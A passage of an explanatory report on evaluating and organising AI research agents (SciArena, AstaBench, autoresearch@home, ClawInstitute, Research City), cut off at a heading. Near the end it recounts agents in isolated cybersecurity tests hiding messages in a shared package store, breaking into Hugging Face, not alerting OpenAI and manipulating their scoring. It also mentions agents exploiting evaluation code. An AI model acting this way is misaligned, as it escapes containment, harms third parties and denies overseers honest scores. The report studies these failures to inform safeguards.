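Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong. SciArena used the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that gives each competitor one number for its strength. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

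P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Suppose A is rated 1,100 and B 1,000. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%.

The rating gap can also be calculated from the win rate. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, its odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of 100 points. With dozens of models, a computer searches for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. Zhao and colleagues handled ties by duplicating every vote and counting half of the tied votes as wins for each side.

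The ratings also allow comparisons between models that were never matched against each other. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C about 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, which is doubtful when researchers in different fields want different things. On the January 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 led in natural science and engineering, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in healthcare, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the humanities and social sciences.

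Overall, o3 ranked first with 1,151 points and Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1,126. With a 25-point gap, o3 should win only about 54% of their comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 had taken part in just 341 comparisons, and a rough calculation puts the 95% margin of error on the gap at about 40 points either way, so the votes could not establish which of the two was better. They did show that o3 was better than Llama 4 Scout, which came last with 830 points and should lose to o3 about 86% of the time.

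The ranking is also purely relative. If every model got worse by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same.

### Whether votes reward style

People may vote for the answer that looks more scholarly. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent. They then measured the remaining bias by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance of winning depended on the answers' length or citations as well as the models' strength. A positive coefficient means a feature attracted votes, and zero means it had no effect.

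| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena, a general-purpose voting site |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that do not support the claim | −0.154 | 0.27 (irrelevant citations) |

SciArena's voters still favoured longer answers, though less strongly than users of the general site did. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer can cover more. The more important difference is in the bottom two rows. On Search Arena, an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as a relevant one, while on SciArena answers lost votes for unsupported claims. An AI model judged which citations supported their claims, so the exact values depend on its accuracy.

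Voters' written comments suggest they cared about substance. Ai2 found that in 985 explanations, the most common reason was citation quality (23.4%), followed by completeness (19.1%) and directly answering the question (16.3%). Structure and readability accounted for 13.2%, and factual accuracy for only 5.0%. Accuracy probably still mattered to voters, but a wrong claim is harder to notice than a missing citation, and checking it may mean reading the source.

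More seriously, comparing the two models' answers would not have revealed a contradictory study that the search had missed. Both models received the same 30 passages, so the study would probably have been missing from both answers. Overlooked evidence was one of the main worries in Ai2's interviews. A participatory benchmark could detect such omissions if its test collection included known contradictory studies.

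It is unclear how much the votes influenced developers. Ai2 recommended the findings to anyone who builds models for scientific literature, but its closing account does not name any model that changed because of the findings. Researchers had a real part in setting the agenda because they chose their own questions, but the organisers chose the models, the search method and the counting rule.

### AI judges in place of voters

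Expert votes are slow and expensive to collect, so an AI that could predict them would be useful. Zhao and colleagues tested how well models do this on 2,000 pairs of answers, 500 from each of four broad disciplines, leaving out ties. The best model, o3, chose the same answer as the human voter 65.1% of the time, and the weakest models did so about 57.5% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%.

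Human experts had agreed with one another 82% of the time, well above the rate for the AI judges, though the comparison is loose because the two checks used different samples. The judges were also models from 2025, and current ones may do better. However, GPT-5 matched the voters less often than the older o3, even when it ran with more reasoning.

Other evaluators already use automatic ratings. In July 2026, the general-purpose voting site Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which rate a model while human votes accumulate. This seems sensible as long as the votes arrive, but if they stop, nobody can tell whether the automatic judge still agrees with people. The same problem arises when AI reviewers grade whole papers.

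### AstaBench: fixed tasks and a price for each answer

AstaBench is Ai2's fixed test for research agents. Its 11 component benchmarks contain more than 2,400 problems covering literature, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Ai2's researchers created seven of the benchmarks, and other research groups created the rest. Many of the literature problems began as requests to Asta, Ai2's set of research agents, from users who had agreed to this use. Researchers' needs influenced the test, but Ai2 decided which requests to include and how to score them.

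Almost three-quarters of the problems reserved for final testing are in components devoted to computer science, going by Bragg and colleagues' counts. A chemist could therefore learn little from the overall score about how an agent would perform in a chemistry laboratory.

AstaBench also records how much each agent spends. An agent can often raise its accuracy by spending more on repeated attempts and taking a majority vote, as happened in Sakana's mathematics runs. The software logs how much each agent uses its underlying models, then multiplies that use by prices from a fixed list, so a later price cut does not make a new agent look more efficient than an old one. The calculation includes discounts for reusing text that the model has already processed, but not those for slower service. If Ai2 updates the price list, it recalculates every result. The figure excludes the engineering work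 needed to build the agent, which can be considerable.

In the first results, from August 2025, Ai2's own Asta v0, which passes each problem to a specialised helper agent, came top with 53.0%. GPT-5 came second with 44.0%, running in ReAct, a simple general-purpose framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A smaller version of GPT-5 scored 32% at only four cents a problem. The best agent built entirely from open-source software and openly available models scored 11.1%. Ai2 both wrote the test and built the winner, but the code and experiment records are public, which helps others check the results.

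Complete research projects were the hardest part. Agents typically carried out up to about 70% of the steps, but if each step independently had a 70% chance of success, a ten-step project would succeed only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). Ai2's best agent also finished only 3% of the harder projects without a fault. Scoring with partial credit would have made the agents look much closer to working alone than they were.

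Ai2 reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the latest full round, in April 2026, scoring 58.0% at an average cost of $3.54 per problem. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Both ran in the simple ReAct framework, as did two other Claude models that also overtook Asta v0. Better general models had therefore largely made up for the lack of specialised design.

However, a Claude model graded the complete research projects, the category in which Claude Opus 4.7 had its clearest lead. Ai2 disclosed this, but the disclosure does not show whether the grader favours Claude models. AI judges score six of the 11 components, which makes the test partly dependent on the companies whose models it evaluates. For the April round, Ai2 had to replace some of the judges because those companies had withdrawn the older versions. The new grader for research projects was stricter about fabricated results, so Ai2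 rescored the earlier agents to keep the comparison fair.

Stronger models have appeared since April, so AstaBench's scores from that month do not show the limits of today's agents. Edison Scientific, which makes AI systems for research, runs a separate biology test in which agents must rebuild the data analysis behind published papers. By mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led that test with an average score of 0.523 at an average cost of $59.27. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with AstaBench, but spending is clearly still part of the result.

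### When test answers leak into training

A public test loses value if its answers enter the training data of the models it measures. AstaBench's search tools hide papers that appeared after Ai2 created each literature test, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned. Bragg and colleagues therefore plan new problems based on findings newer than the models' training data.

Other groups already replace their problems regularly. Princeton University's *SciConBench* gives agents scientific questions that experts have already answered in writing, and adds new ones every month. Its test environment is designed to stop agents from finding the published answers when they search the web. The best agent in its first paper scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and coverage. The team behind Terminal-Bench-Science, a test that first appeared in August 2026, plans to retire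 tasks that turn out to be badly specified or that agents come to solve too easily.

Renewing the problems makes leaks less damaging, but it also makes scores from different months harder to compare, and someone has to keep writing good problems. SciArena had an advantage because its users brought new questions, but that supply ended when the site closed. Its published votes could also help a developer train a model to please similar voters.

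Scores can also jump for reasons other than leakage. CORE-Bench, a version of which is included in AstaBench, tests whether an agent can reproduce published results. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, declared CORE-Bench solved after running Claude Opus 4.5 with different supporting software and correcting grading errors by hand. Some of the earlier failures had evidently come from the test and the software around the model.

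### Problems that a laboratory can check

Biologists have tried to avoid both votes and leaked answers by choosing problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026, Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for science, published twelve Millennium Problems for biology. Samuel Rodriques, who presented the list for the two organisations, called it "the last reasonable eval for AI in biology". According to *No. 027* (Torres, 2026), each problem needed an objective endpoint that a standard wet laboratory, one equipped for chemicals and living material, could check within days to weeks.

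*The Millennium Problems for Biology*, from Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, sets the problem of designing a better Rubisco, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide. The new enzyme must distinguish carbon dioxide from oxygen at least as well as a red alga's Rubisco and work at least as fast as maize's. The paper requires a laboratory to measure it alongside both natural enzymes, and a panel's opinion of the design would not affect the result.

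Another problem is to design enzymes that cut chosen proteins at chosen places inside living cells. The organisers require 20 preregistered targets, so everyone can see which targets were fixed before the attempt. Solvers then have 24 hours to produce their designs and may not screen candidates in the laboratory. More than 80% must work, which means at least 17 of the 20. A model can't have memorised the answers, because they don't exist before the test begins.

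Even these criteria leave room for judgement. To solve the origin-of-life problem, a laboratory must produce self-replicating cells from a "plausible primordial soup", and experts could disagree for years about what is plausible. The organisers would reject by default any solution in which the existence of heritable information is controversial. This rule would help keep weak claims from winning, but it could also exclude a correct result that most biologists are slow to accept.

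Edison Scientific and FutureHouse admitted only problems with quick, clear checks. This rule left out the slow, ambiguous testing that Zitnik considers typical of biomedicine, where better agents might be most useful. Their criteria also concern results far more than how the work is done. The mouse experiments need ethics approval, but an agent could design an excellent enzyme and still not meet the standards of Ai2's interviewees for privacy or transparency.

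Choosing the problems still sets the research agenda, and here the organisations that chose them also build AI systems for science. The list credits one problem, a living cell that reads its genetic code four bases at a time instead of three, to the biologist Erika Alden DeBenedictis. A few days after the list appeared, another biologist published a rival, *Josie's List of Bio Problems that need solving* (Zayner, 2026). Zayner asked for cheaper biological manufacturing, better recording of brain activity and large-scale creation of embryos, the last of which is Zayner's own field.

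Zayner also wanted a better stand-in for human biology than the mouse, arguing that 90% of the diseases cured in mice have no relevance to people. Two of the twelve problems (freezing and reviving whole animals, and regrowing lost limbs) define success by results in mice. A laboratory can check those results within weeks, but if Zayner is right, an agent could pass both tests without bringing patients much closer to a treatment.

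## Autoresearch@home and ClawInstitute: open networks of research agents

The researchers who voted in SciArena judged systems that other people built and ran. Two projects launched in March 2026 opened more of the research process to outside participants. Autoresearch@home let anyone with an agent and a graphics processor (GPU) join a shared search for better ways to train a language model. ClawInstitute, from a Harvard laboratory, gave agents a place to propose, criticise and revise scientific claims.

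### The autoresearch loop

Autoresearch@home builds on *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The program has three main files. The first prepares the training data and contains the scoring code, and nobody edits it. The second contains the language model and its training procedure, which the agent may rewrite freely. The third is a page of plain-text instructions and is the only file the user edits.

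The agent then repeats a simple loop:

1. Read the instructions, the current code and the results so far.
2. Choose a change, such as a different learning rate or a new component, and edit the training code.
3. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
4. Score the model on validation text, which is text that it did not see in training.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, or restore the previous version if it did not.

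At this pace an agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Karpathy suggests turning off all permission requests, so the agent never waits for approval. That is the opposite of the Data Director's rule, though a failed five-minute training run does much less harm than publishing the wrong dataset.

The score is the number of bits per byte. Each piece of text adds −log₂ *p* bits to a total, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that piece coming next. A probability of 1/4 adds two bits, and a probability of 1/2 adds one. The scoring code divides the total by the length of the text in bytes, so a lower score means better prediction. Vocabulary size does not affect the measure, so different designs can be compared fairly.

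adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that one 10.5-hour session improved the score by 2.8%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The agent also found an omission that the code's maintainers had missed, as one part of the model lacked regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting.

Fortune (2026) reported a longer run of 700 experiments that produced 20 improvements, which Karpathy transferred to a larger model. *nanochat*, his project for training a small chatbot cheaply, has a leaderboard for the time needed to train a model on eight GPUs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a separate set of tasks. The agent's changes cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

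Just before that, people had cut it by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, by switching to a different training dataset. An agent running autoresearch could not have made that change, because the data are in the file that nobody edits. Karpathy's limits on what the agent could change thus excluded the kind of decision that had recently helped most.

METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, lists autoresearch's speed-ups as anecdotal evidence that agents can accelerate AI research. Critics told Fortune that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, which companies have used for years to tune machine-learning systems automatically. One commenter in hopechong's online discussion *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026) argued that ordinary statistical search would have found most of the changes much faster.

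Karpathy replied there that the agent falls back on tuning when its instructions are not specific. For a second round, he told it to take ideas from another open-source project. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new model components, some of which helped. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, to 1.65 hours. As in Fujimura's experiments, a sentence of instruction seems to have changed the kind of research the agent did.

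The choice of agent also matters. Saponati's *research loops* compares several models with random search, using ten runs of the loop for each model, which is more informative than one successful overnight run. Two OpenAI models made steady progress, but a third, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse than random search.

### A shared memory for volunteers' agents

Fortune reported that Karpathy wanted the next version to be "massively collaborative". Autoresearch@home attempted this within days. It took its name from SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their home computers to the search for extraterrestrial radio signals.

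The main addition was a shared memory. Austin Baggio, one of the project's founders, wrote in the announcement *Autoresearch@home* that agents could read earlier experiments, avoid repeating them and build on each other's results in real time. A volunteer supplied an agent and a GPU. The agent looked up the best result so far, picked an experiment, ran it on the volunteer's machine and published the outcome, even if the experiment failed. If the score beat the record, that version became the new baseline for every other agent.

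No central planner assigned work in Autoresearch@home. *Agora* (2026), which presents a similar system with added attribution and verification, traces the general idea to Michael Polanyi's 1962 account of science, in which individuals choose their own problems and coordinate through shared public knowledge. Autoresearch@home applied this idea to a very narrow problem, in which every participant was trying to lower the same number.

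The most detailed figures come from a secondary summary, BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*. In four days the network grew from 13 agents to more than 80 and ran about 2,300 experiments. The figures are best treated as approximate because BestHub's account of Karpathy's own run (276 experiments and 29 improvements) differs from Fortune's. One volunteer can run several agents, so the number of people who took part is unknown. It is unclear whether the project is still active.

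BestHub lists the gains separately and gives no total. Halving the batch size, which doubled the number of updates in five minutes, improved the score by 0.007 bits per byte. Better starting values for parts of the model, along with related adjustments, improved it by about 0.004. The best design had 12 layers. A 16-layer model trained more slowly, so it completed 23% fewer updates and scored worse.

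Agents also took on different roles without anyone assigning them. Some ran experiments, while others verified results or analysed everybody's data. One agent ran 188 experiments in a day, and another produced 5,895 hypotheses that no agent ever tested. GPU time was evidently scarcer than ideas, so the people who supplied it had more influence than those whose agents only made suggestions.

### Whether agents search better together

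Adding machines doesn't automatically make a search more efficient. hopechong started a discussion about an agent with 16 GPUs that reached the same result as a single GPU in an eighth of the time. One participant pointed out that the agent therefore used twice as much GPU time. An agent can use the result of one experiment to choose the next, but not when both run simultaneously. However, trying many changes at once may reveal combinations that a step-by-step search would miss.

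The best evidence that sharing helps comes from a more controlled system. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of nine agents with a single autoresearch agent, using the same AI model and either the same number of experiments or the same experiment budget. The team had no central planner. Its agents criticised each other's proposals on a forum before using any computing time, recorded dead ends and regrouped when progress stopped.

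Starting from Karpathy's code, the team took 34 experiments to reach a score of about 0.978, while the single agent took 65. In a second comparison, both started from a model that the team had already improved. The team accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent accepted none in 100. The team's first success came from changing the order of two operations, a change the single agent had never proposed.

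Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the agents worked alone, with no shared record or feedback, their best language-model score was 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full team. The value of sharing varied widely between tasks. Isolated agents did almost as well as the team at predicting whether a drug candidate would block a heart channel (0.853 compared with 0.867), but much worse on a task about communication between cells (0.435 compared with 0.924). The comparisons equalised the experiments but not the use of the language model, which was higher for the team, so someone whose main expense is the AI model might still prefer a single agent.

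### The best of 2,000 useless changes

False discoveries become more likely as more volunteers join a network. Training starts from random values, so the same code gives slightly different scores each time it runs. If enough agents try changes that do nothing, one of them will score better by chance and appear to have made a discovery.

Suppose agents try 2,000 useless changes and the scores vary according to a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Let *p* be the chance that one run beats the true baseline by some margin. The chance that none of the 2,000 runs does so is

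(1 − p)^2000

For this to equal one half, *p* must be about 0.00035, or one in 2,900. On a normal curve, that corresponds to 3.4 standard deviations, so the best of 2,000 useless changes will typically look about that much better than the baseline. Anyone who saw only that result would take it for a real improvement.

One agent in the network measured the noise by training with 100 different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting values. BestHub reports a spread of about 0.002 bits per byte. If this is a standard deviation, the luckiest change with no real effect would appear to gain about 0.0068, almost as much as the 0.007 from halving the batch size. Halving the batch size probably does help, because it also produced the largest gain in the session adlrocha describes. The smaller gains are more doubtful, and BestHub notes that many claimed improvements fall within the noise.

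The loop makes this problem worse by keeping any change that beats the best result so far. If the changes are useless, every run so far is equally likely to have the best result by luck. The first change therefore beats the baseline with probability 1/2, the second beats both earlier runs with probability 1/3, and so on. The sum of these fractions is the average number of useless changes the agent will keep.

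| Useless changes tried | Typical best result, in standard deviations | Changes kept by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 700 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

Karpathy's results look much better than this. A chart in Garry's List shows an early run that kept 15 of 83 changes, and a longer run reported in Fortune found 20 improvements in 700. Luck alone would have produced about four in the early run and six in the longer one. At least some of the improvements were therefore real, but we can't tell which ones from the totals.

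A lucky record also blocks later progress. If the record is 0.006 better than the model's true average, a real improvement of 0.003 will usually score worse than the record, and the agent will discard it. In a shared network, one such score would mislead everyone. Gao and colleagues faced a version of this problem, and one of their team's seven accepted improvements was a new measurement of the starting model that accounted for the noise.

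Repeating the promising runs solves much of this with little extra computation. Suppose a change must beat an accurately measured baseline by two standard deviations. About 46 of the 2,000 useless changes would pass the first run. If those 46 were rerun with a new seed, only about one would pass again, and a third run would almost certainly eliminate it. The extra runs would take about four hours of GPU time, compared with 167 hours for the original 2,000.

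A strict threshold also rejects small but real gains. A gain of one standard deviation would pass the first test only 16% of the time and both tests less than 3% of the time. Averaging several runs of each promising change would catch more of these gains but use more GPU time. Gao and colleagues compromised by requiring a second seed before a result within the noise could become the new baseline.

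In autoresearch@home, checking seems to have depended on agents choosing to do it. The verifiers and the agent that ran 100 seeds did useful work, but it did not count toward the score. An agent that spent the day rechecking other agents' records would set none of its own. Prime Intellect, a company that ran its own training contest for agents, instead made statistical significance a rule for setting a record.

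### Overfitting to a shared score

A second problem is that every run uses the same validation text, which new random seeds do not change. Any finite sample of text has quirks, so after thousands of experiments agents may have overfit to the shared score by selecting changes that suit those quirks but would not help with other text. This can happen even though no model trained on the validation text directly. A participant in the discussion asked Karpathy whether autoresearch was finding ideas of general use or was just "industrialized overfitting", and another answered that machine-learning researchers mostly do the same thing by hand.

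Finding out requires testing the final model on data that played no part in the search. Bespoke Labs does this in AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 research tasks that shows agents their validation scores but ranks them on hidden tests. Karpathy's move to a larger model and a different set of tasks was a reasonable check of the same kind, though repeated attempts on the leaderboard could eventually make that test less reliable too.

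Gao and colleagues show how a gain can shrink outside the test that produced it. Their agents improved a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, using measurements from a single experiment on the virus that causes COVID-19. The best run raised the method's rank correlation, where 1 means that it puts the mutations in exactly the right order, from 0.747 to 0.840. The researchers then froze the method and applied it to all 217 experiments in a standard collection, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700.

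The improvement was still substantial, but less than half as large. Overfitting may not explain all of the difference, since the researchers had chosen the first experiment partly because the old method did badly on it. The final method also became slightly worse at predicting the size of each effect, which was not part of the agents' score.

Open networks make another kind of gaming possible because everyone can read the scoring code. BestHub describes a related project in which agents working on mathematical problems could collect the best known solutions from public repositories and study the evaluation code to exploit its numerical tolerances. Public scoring code also lets outsiders audit the test. A project could publish the code and keep a small set of final test data secret, but then volunteers would have to trust whoever held the data.

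### Comparing fast and slow machines

Autoresearch runs every experiment for five minutes, whatever the machine. Karpathy notes that this finds the best model for a particular machine in that time, but that results from different machines are not comparable. This drawback was small for one person with one GPU but is serious for a network that gives everyone the same baseline.

A faster GPU processes more text in five minutes, so it can set a record without a new idea. In the discussion that hopechong started, the agent with 16 GPUs found that experiments scored better on the newer H200s than on the H100s. It then screened ideas on the H100s and tested the winners on the H200s, which is sensible when one agent controls both. In a volunteer network, the owner of an older GPU might find a good change and still not come close to the record.

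As a remedy, each agent could first run the current best code on its own machine, then publish the difference between that result and its own. This would remove most of the advantage of a fast GPU, but it requires an extra run, and the difference may not hold on other machines either. The 16-layer model lost partly because it completed fewer updates in five minutes, and on a faster machine it might complete enough to win.

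Prime Intellect counted training steps instead of minutes, so the speed of the machine no longer mattered. But a step count doesn't penalise a change that makes every step take twice as long. Someone who pays for GPU time would probably prefer minutes, while a scientist studying how models learn might prefer steps. The choice of unit therefore favours some kinds of improvement and some volunteers over others.

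Both kinds of contest reward fast early progress. Another participant in the discussion worried that a change could help in the first five minutes and then stop the model from improving. Longer runs would reveal this, but most volunteers could complete fewer of them.

### ClawInstitute: agents that review each other

Outside language-model training, agents often have no score they can check in five minutes. ClawInstitute relies on criticism instead. Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) describes it as a "research exchange for AI scientists", where agents publish ideas, challenge claims and build on one another's work.

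Ada Fang and Shanghua Gao, who also worked on *AutoScientists*, lead the project at Harvard. They modeled it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. In *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for "AI Scientists" to Collaborate* (John, 2026), Gao says the team wanted a version that could "solve research problems with real scientific tools".

The agents can use ToolUniverse, the laboratory's library of more than 1,000 tools for analysing data and running computer experiments. An agent can read a paper, post an idea, test it with a tool and wait for other agents to comment. If they find a mistake, the first agent revises the idea and adjusts how it works in future. A regular signal called a heartbeat wakes the agents, so they can continue day and night without a person asking for each step.

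The researchers tested the platform on a protein. The agents proposed mutations that might make it work better. Over several rounds, the researchers revealed results from existing laboratory experiments, and the agents used them to choose the next mutations. John reports that the agents found ways to improve the protein's activity, but gives neither the size of the improvement nor a comparison with a single agent.

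Using old results made the test quick and cheap because nobody had to make a new protein. But the agents could get answers only about mutations that someone had already measured, and some of those measurements may have been in the models' training data. Fang and Gao were planning tests in real laboratories in March 2026. The comparisons in *AutoScientists* support the general approach of sharing results and criticising proposals, but that system had a fixed team and clear scores, so the comparisons do not show that an open exchange of claims works equally well.

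Agreement among agents is weak evidence. Fang warns that AI models tend to be very similar and very agreeable, so a group of them may approve a bad idea together. An open network could reduce this risk if its members brought different models, which Saponati's comparison suggests would search differently. It would help less if most volunteers used the same popular agent.

The laboratory decides how the exchange works. Fang and Gao launched the agents, gave them their tools and designed them to review each other. Outsiders have a clearer way to contribute through the tool library. Zitnik Lab's *ToolUniverse Documentation* invites community contributions and explains how to connect agents from several companies. A biologist who adds a tool for a neglected kind of data could widen what the agents can study. Neither the launch statement nor John's article describes a way for outsiders to change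 the review rules.

People also still choose the subject. Fang found that agents left to talk among themselves produced nothing useful, because they lacked a sense of what makes a good question. "Humans are still essential, because we set the direction," Fang told John. Who sets that direction matters for participation, and in the protein test it was the laboratory's own researchers.

### What volunteers control

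Volunteers in autoresearch@home had more direct power over the research than survey respondents do. They could choose an agent, write its instructions and start an experiment without asking anyone. If the experiment set a record, the result changed what every other agent did next, without needing a committee's approval. Karpathy's second round suggests that writing the instructions gives people real control.

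This power did not extend to the goal, which the founders had taken from Karpathy. It was to reach a low number of bits per byte after five minutes of training. A volunteer who cared more about a model that uses little electricity or works well in Swahili could have their agent try changes with that aim, but the network would adopt them only if they also improved the English-language score. In Arnstein's terms, volunteers had something like delegated power over experiments but no power over their purpose.

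Influence also depended on equipment. The agent that ran 188 experiments in one day accounted for about 8% of the network's four-day total. Unlike SciArena's panel, participants didn't have to show expertise, but they all needed a GPU, and those with faster ones had a better chance of setting the baseline. A shared queue in which volunteers voted on untested ideas might have given more weight to people with good ideas but slower computers. It would also have slowed the search, and voters might have chosen worse experiments than the agents did.

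Volunteers also could not put much pressure on the organisers by leaving. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the price given in *nanochat*, 2,000 five-minute experiments would cost around $500, plus the cost of running the agents. The organisers could have bought that much computing themselves. The volunteers' contribution was useful but easy to replace, whereas the workers in UTOPIA had a union agreement that their employers could not easily ignore. Formal proposals for governing agent populations are meant to give participants firmer rights.

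Because the software is open source, people can also copy the project and change its goal. Karpathy invited others to make their own versions. Simon Willison reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, adapted the loop to speed up Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages. Lütke supplied a different test, and about 120 experiments led to 93 changes and made Liquid 53% faster at its main job.

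People can therefore escape somebody else's metric by copying the code, although this also lets them use the system for purposes the founders would reject. Copying works best for someone who, like Lütke, can write a good automatic test and pay for the experiments. A volunteer who left autoresearch@home to pursue a different goal could take the code and the lessons learned so far, but would have to recruit other volunteers before a new shared memory would be much use.

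## Proposed institutions for large populations of research agents

Autoresearch@home had few rules beyond a shared score and a shared record of results. Two papers from late 2026 argue that larger populations need much more. Once thousands of research agents work together, the rules for combining their work matter as much as the design of any one agent. These rules, which social scientists call institutions, determine who may take part, who gets resources, who checks the results and who can overrule whom.

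*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running system that distributes computing time through competitive grants. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) presents general principles and a journal for agents that applies some of them.

### The incident behind both papers

Both papers start from the same failure in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were taking OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation, when they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information about the tests. Within days, one agent was assigning many of the tasks, and the group had invented mailboxes, recruiters, veto conventions and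 cryptographic signatures.

Investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI but none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers and began manipulating the system that would score them.

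Asaria and colleagues conclude that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not its designers plan for it, so designers should plan how it does so. One incident is limited evidence for such a general claim, and the agents in it were taking hacking tests in which some tasks were impossible. *The Station* (2025) offers some support from agents doing research. Agents that shared an environment without set objectives developed their own culture and division of labour, along with some collective delusions.

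More rules might not have helped, since many of the July agents recognised that attacking a real company lay outside their assignment, and most carried on. Asaria and colleagues argue that institutions should limit what agents can do instead of telling them how to behave. They cite a simulated market in which enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference.

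*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that rules matter. In its game, three agents choose how much to contribute to a common fund, and a rule decides what happens to them if the fund falls short. Chen kept everything else fixed and compared five rules across seven AI models and 33,924 games. Depending on the model, the share of agents eliminated was 22 to 58 percentage points higher under the most dangerous rule than under the safest.

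However, no rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best with Gemini 3 Pro and worst with four of the others. Letting the agents vote on whom to eliminate was the most dangerous rule for GPT-5.1. A designer who tests rules on one model therefore can't assume the rules will be safe with its successor.

### Grants instead of orders

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone work at Transformer Lab, a Canadian startup with a team of four, according to BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus*. They object to the usual ways of organising agents. They argue that a supervisor agent that assigns all the work would have to predict which questions will prove fruitful, and that an unorganised swarm wastes effort because language models keep generating the same ideas. In one study they cite, about 95% of 4,000 machine-generated research ideas were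 duplicates.

In their system, Research City, the basic unit is an agent called a principal investigator, which has a lasting identity, a memory and a disposition. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute what others have found. They belong to labs, which compete for computing credit in four steps:

1. A person called the mayor issues a call for proposals, with a brief, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which labs receive it.
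2. Each principal investigator in those labs writes a proposal, or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers the method, one the value for money and one the boldness of the idea.
4. The best proposals receive credit, and anything unspent returns to the pool.

Once funded, a principal investigator directs about a hundred other agents. Skeptics apply for credit in the same way and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Labs present results at occasional conferences, unlike autoresearch@home's agents, which shared everything immediately. Asaria and colleagues chose occasional conferences because groups in constant contact tend to settle early on one answer, sometimes the wrong one.

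About 10,000 agents have done research in Research City. Its labs have filed about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. The mayor first asked for better methods of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The labs converged on growth, which means building a large model from a smaller trained one.

One lab measured a small gain but could not say whether to count the computation used to train the small model. Another lab, which had no stake in that result, won a grant to repeat the work with that computation included. The model it grew from a small one had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) than the same model trained from scratch. The lab then plotted how perplexity falls as models trained from scratch receive more computation, and found that the grown model needed about 30% less computation to reach the same perplexity.

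Three runs of each method make a lucky score unlikely, since the spread among the from-scratch runs was almost a hundred times smaller than the gap. But all three shared a baseline that was very different from the earlier lab's, because the second lab had rebuilt the training text. If that baseline was weak, repeating it would not reveal the problem. Other labs have tested the claim and disagree, and the mayor has opened a new call to settle it.

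Even if the saving is real, grants and reviews may not have produced it. Asaria and colleagues have not yet given a swarm or a supervisor the same calls and computing, although they propose to. They do cite an experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. Transformer Lab also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers Primus, the software that carries out Research City's projects, to the public.

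The trial exposed some weaknesses. One small call drew nearly a hundred proposals, because writing one takes an agent almost no effort. An agent looking through the jobs running on the shared computers mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Much as in July, agents could see other labs' work on the shared computers even though the rules kept the labs separate.

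### What the mayor controls

One person, the mayor, holds all human authority in Research City. The mayor writes the calls, chooses which labs receive them, sets the judges' instructions and decides how much computing is available. The calls on pretraining grew narrower as the mayor read the labs' papers. Asaria and colleagues stress that the mayor never tells an agent what to work on, but a narrow call to chosen labs comes close to an assignment, even if any agent may decline it. Nobody else has a formal say in goals or acceptable risk, so this is central development with extensive delegation.

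They see the computing pool as the natural point of human control. Agents asked to improve their own institutions could rewrite calls, invitations and judges, which are only text, but could not enlarge the pool. However, a computing budget limits how much research the agents do and has little effect on its direction. It also works only if agents can't get computing elsewhere, and the July agents did get into another company's systems.

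### A journal with rules that agents can read

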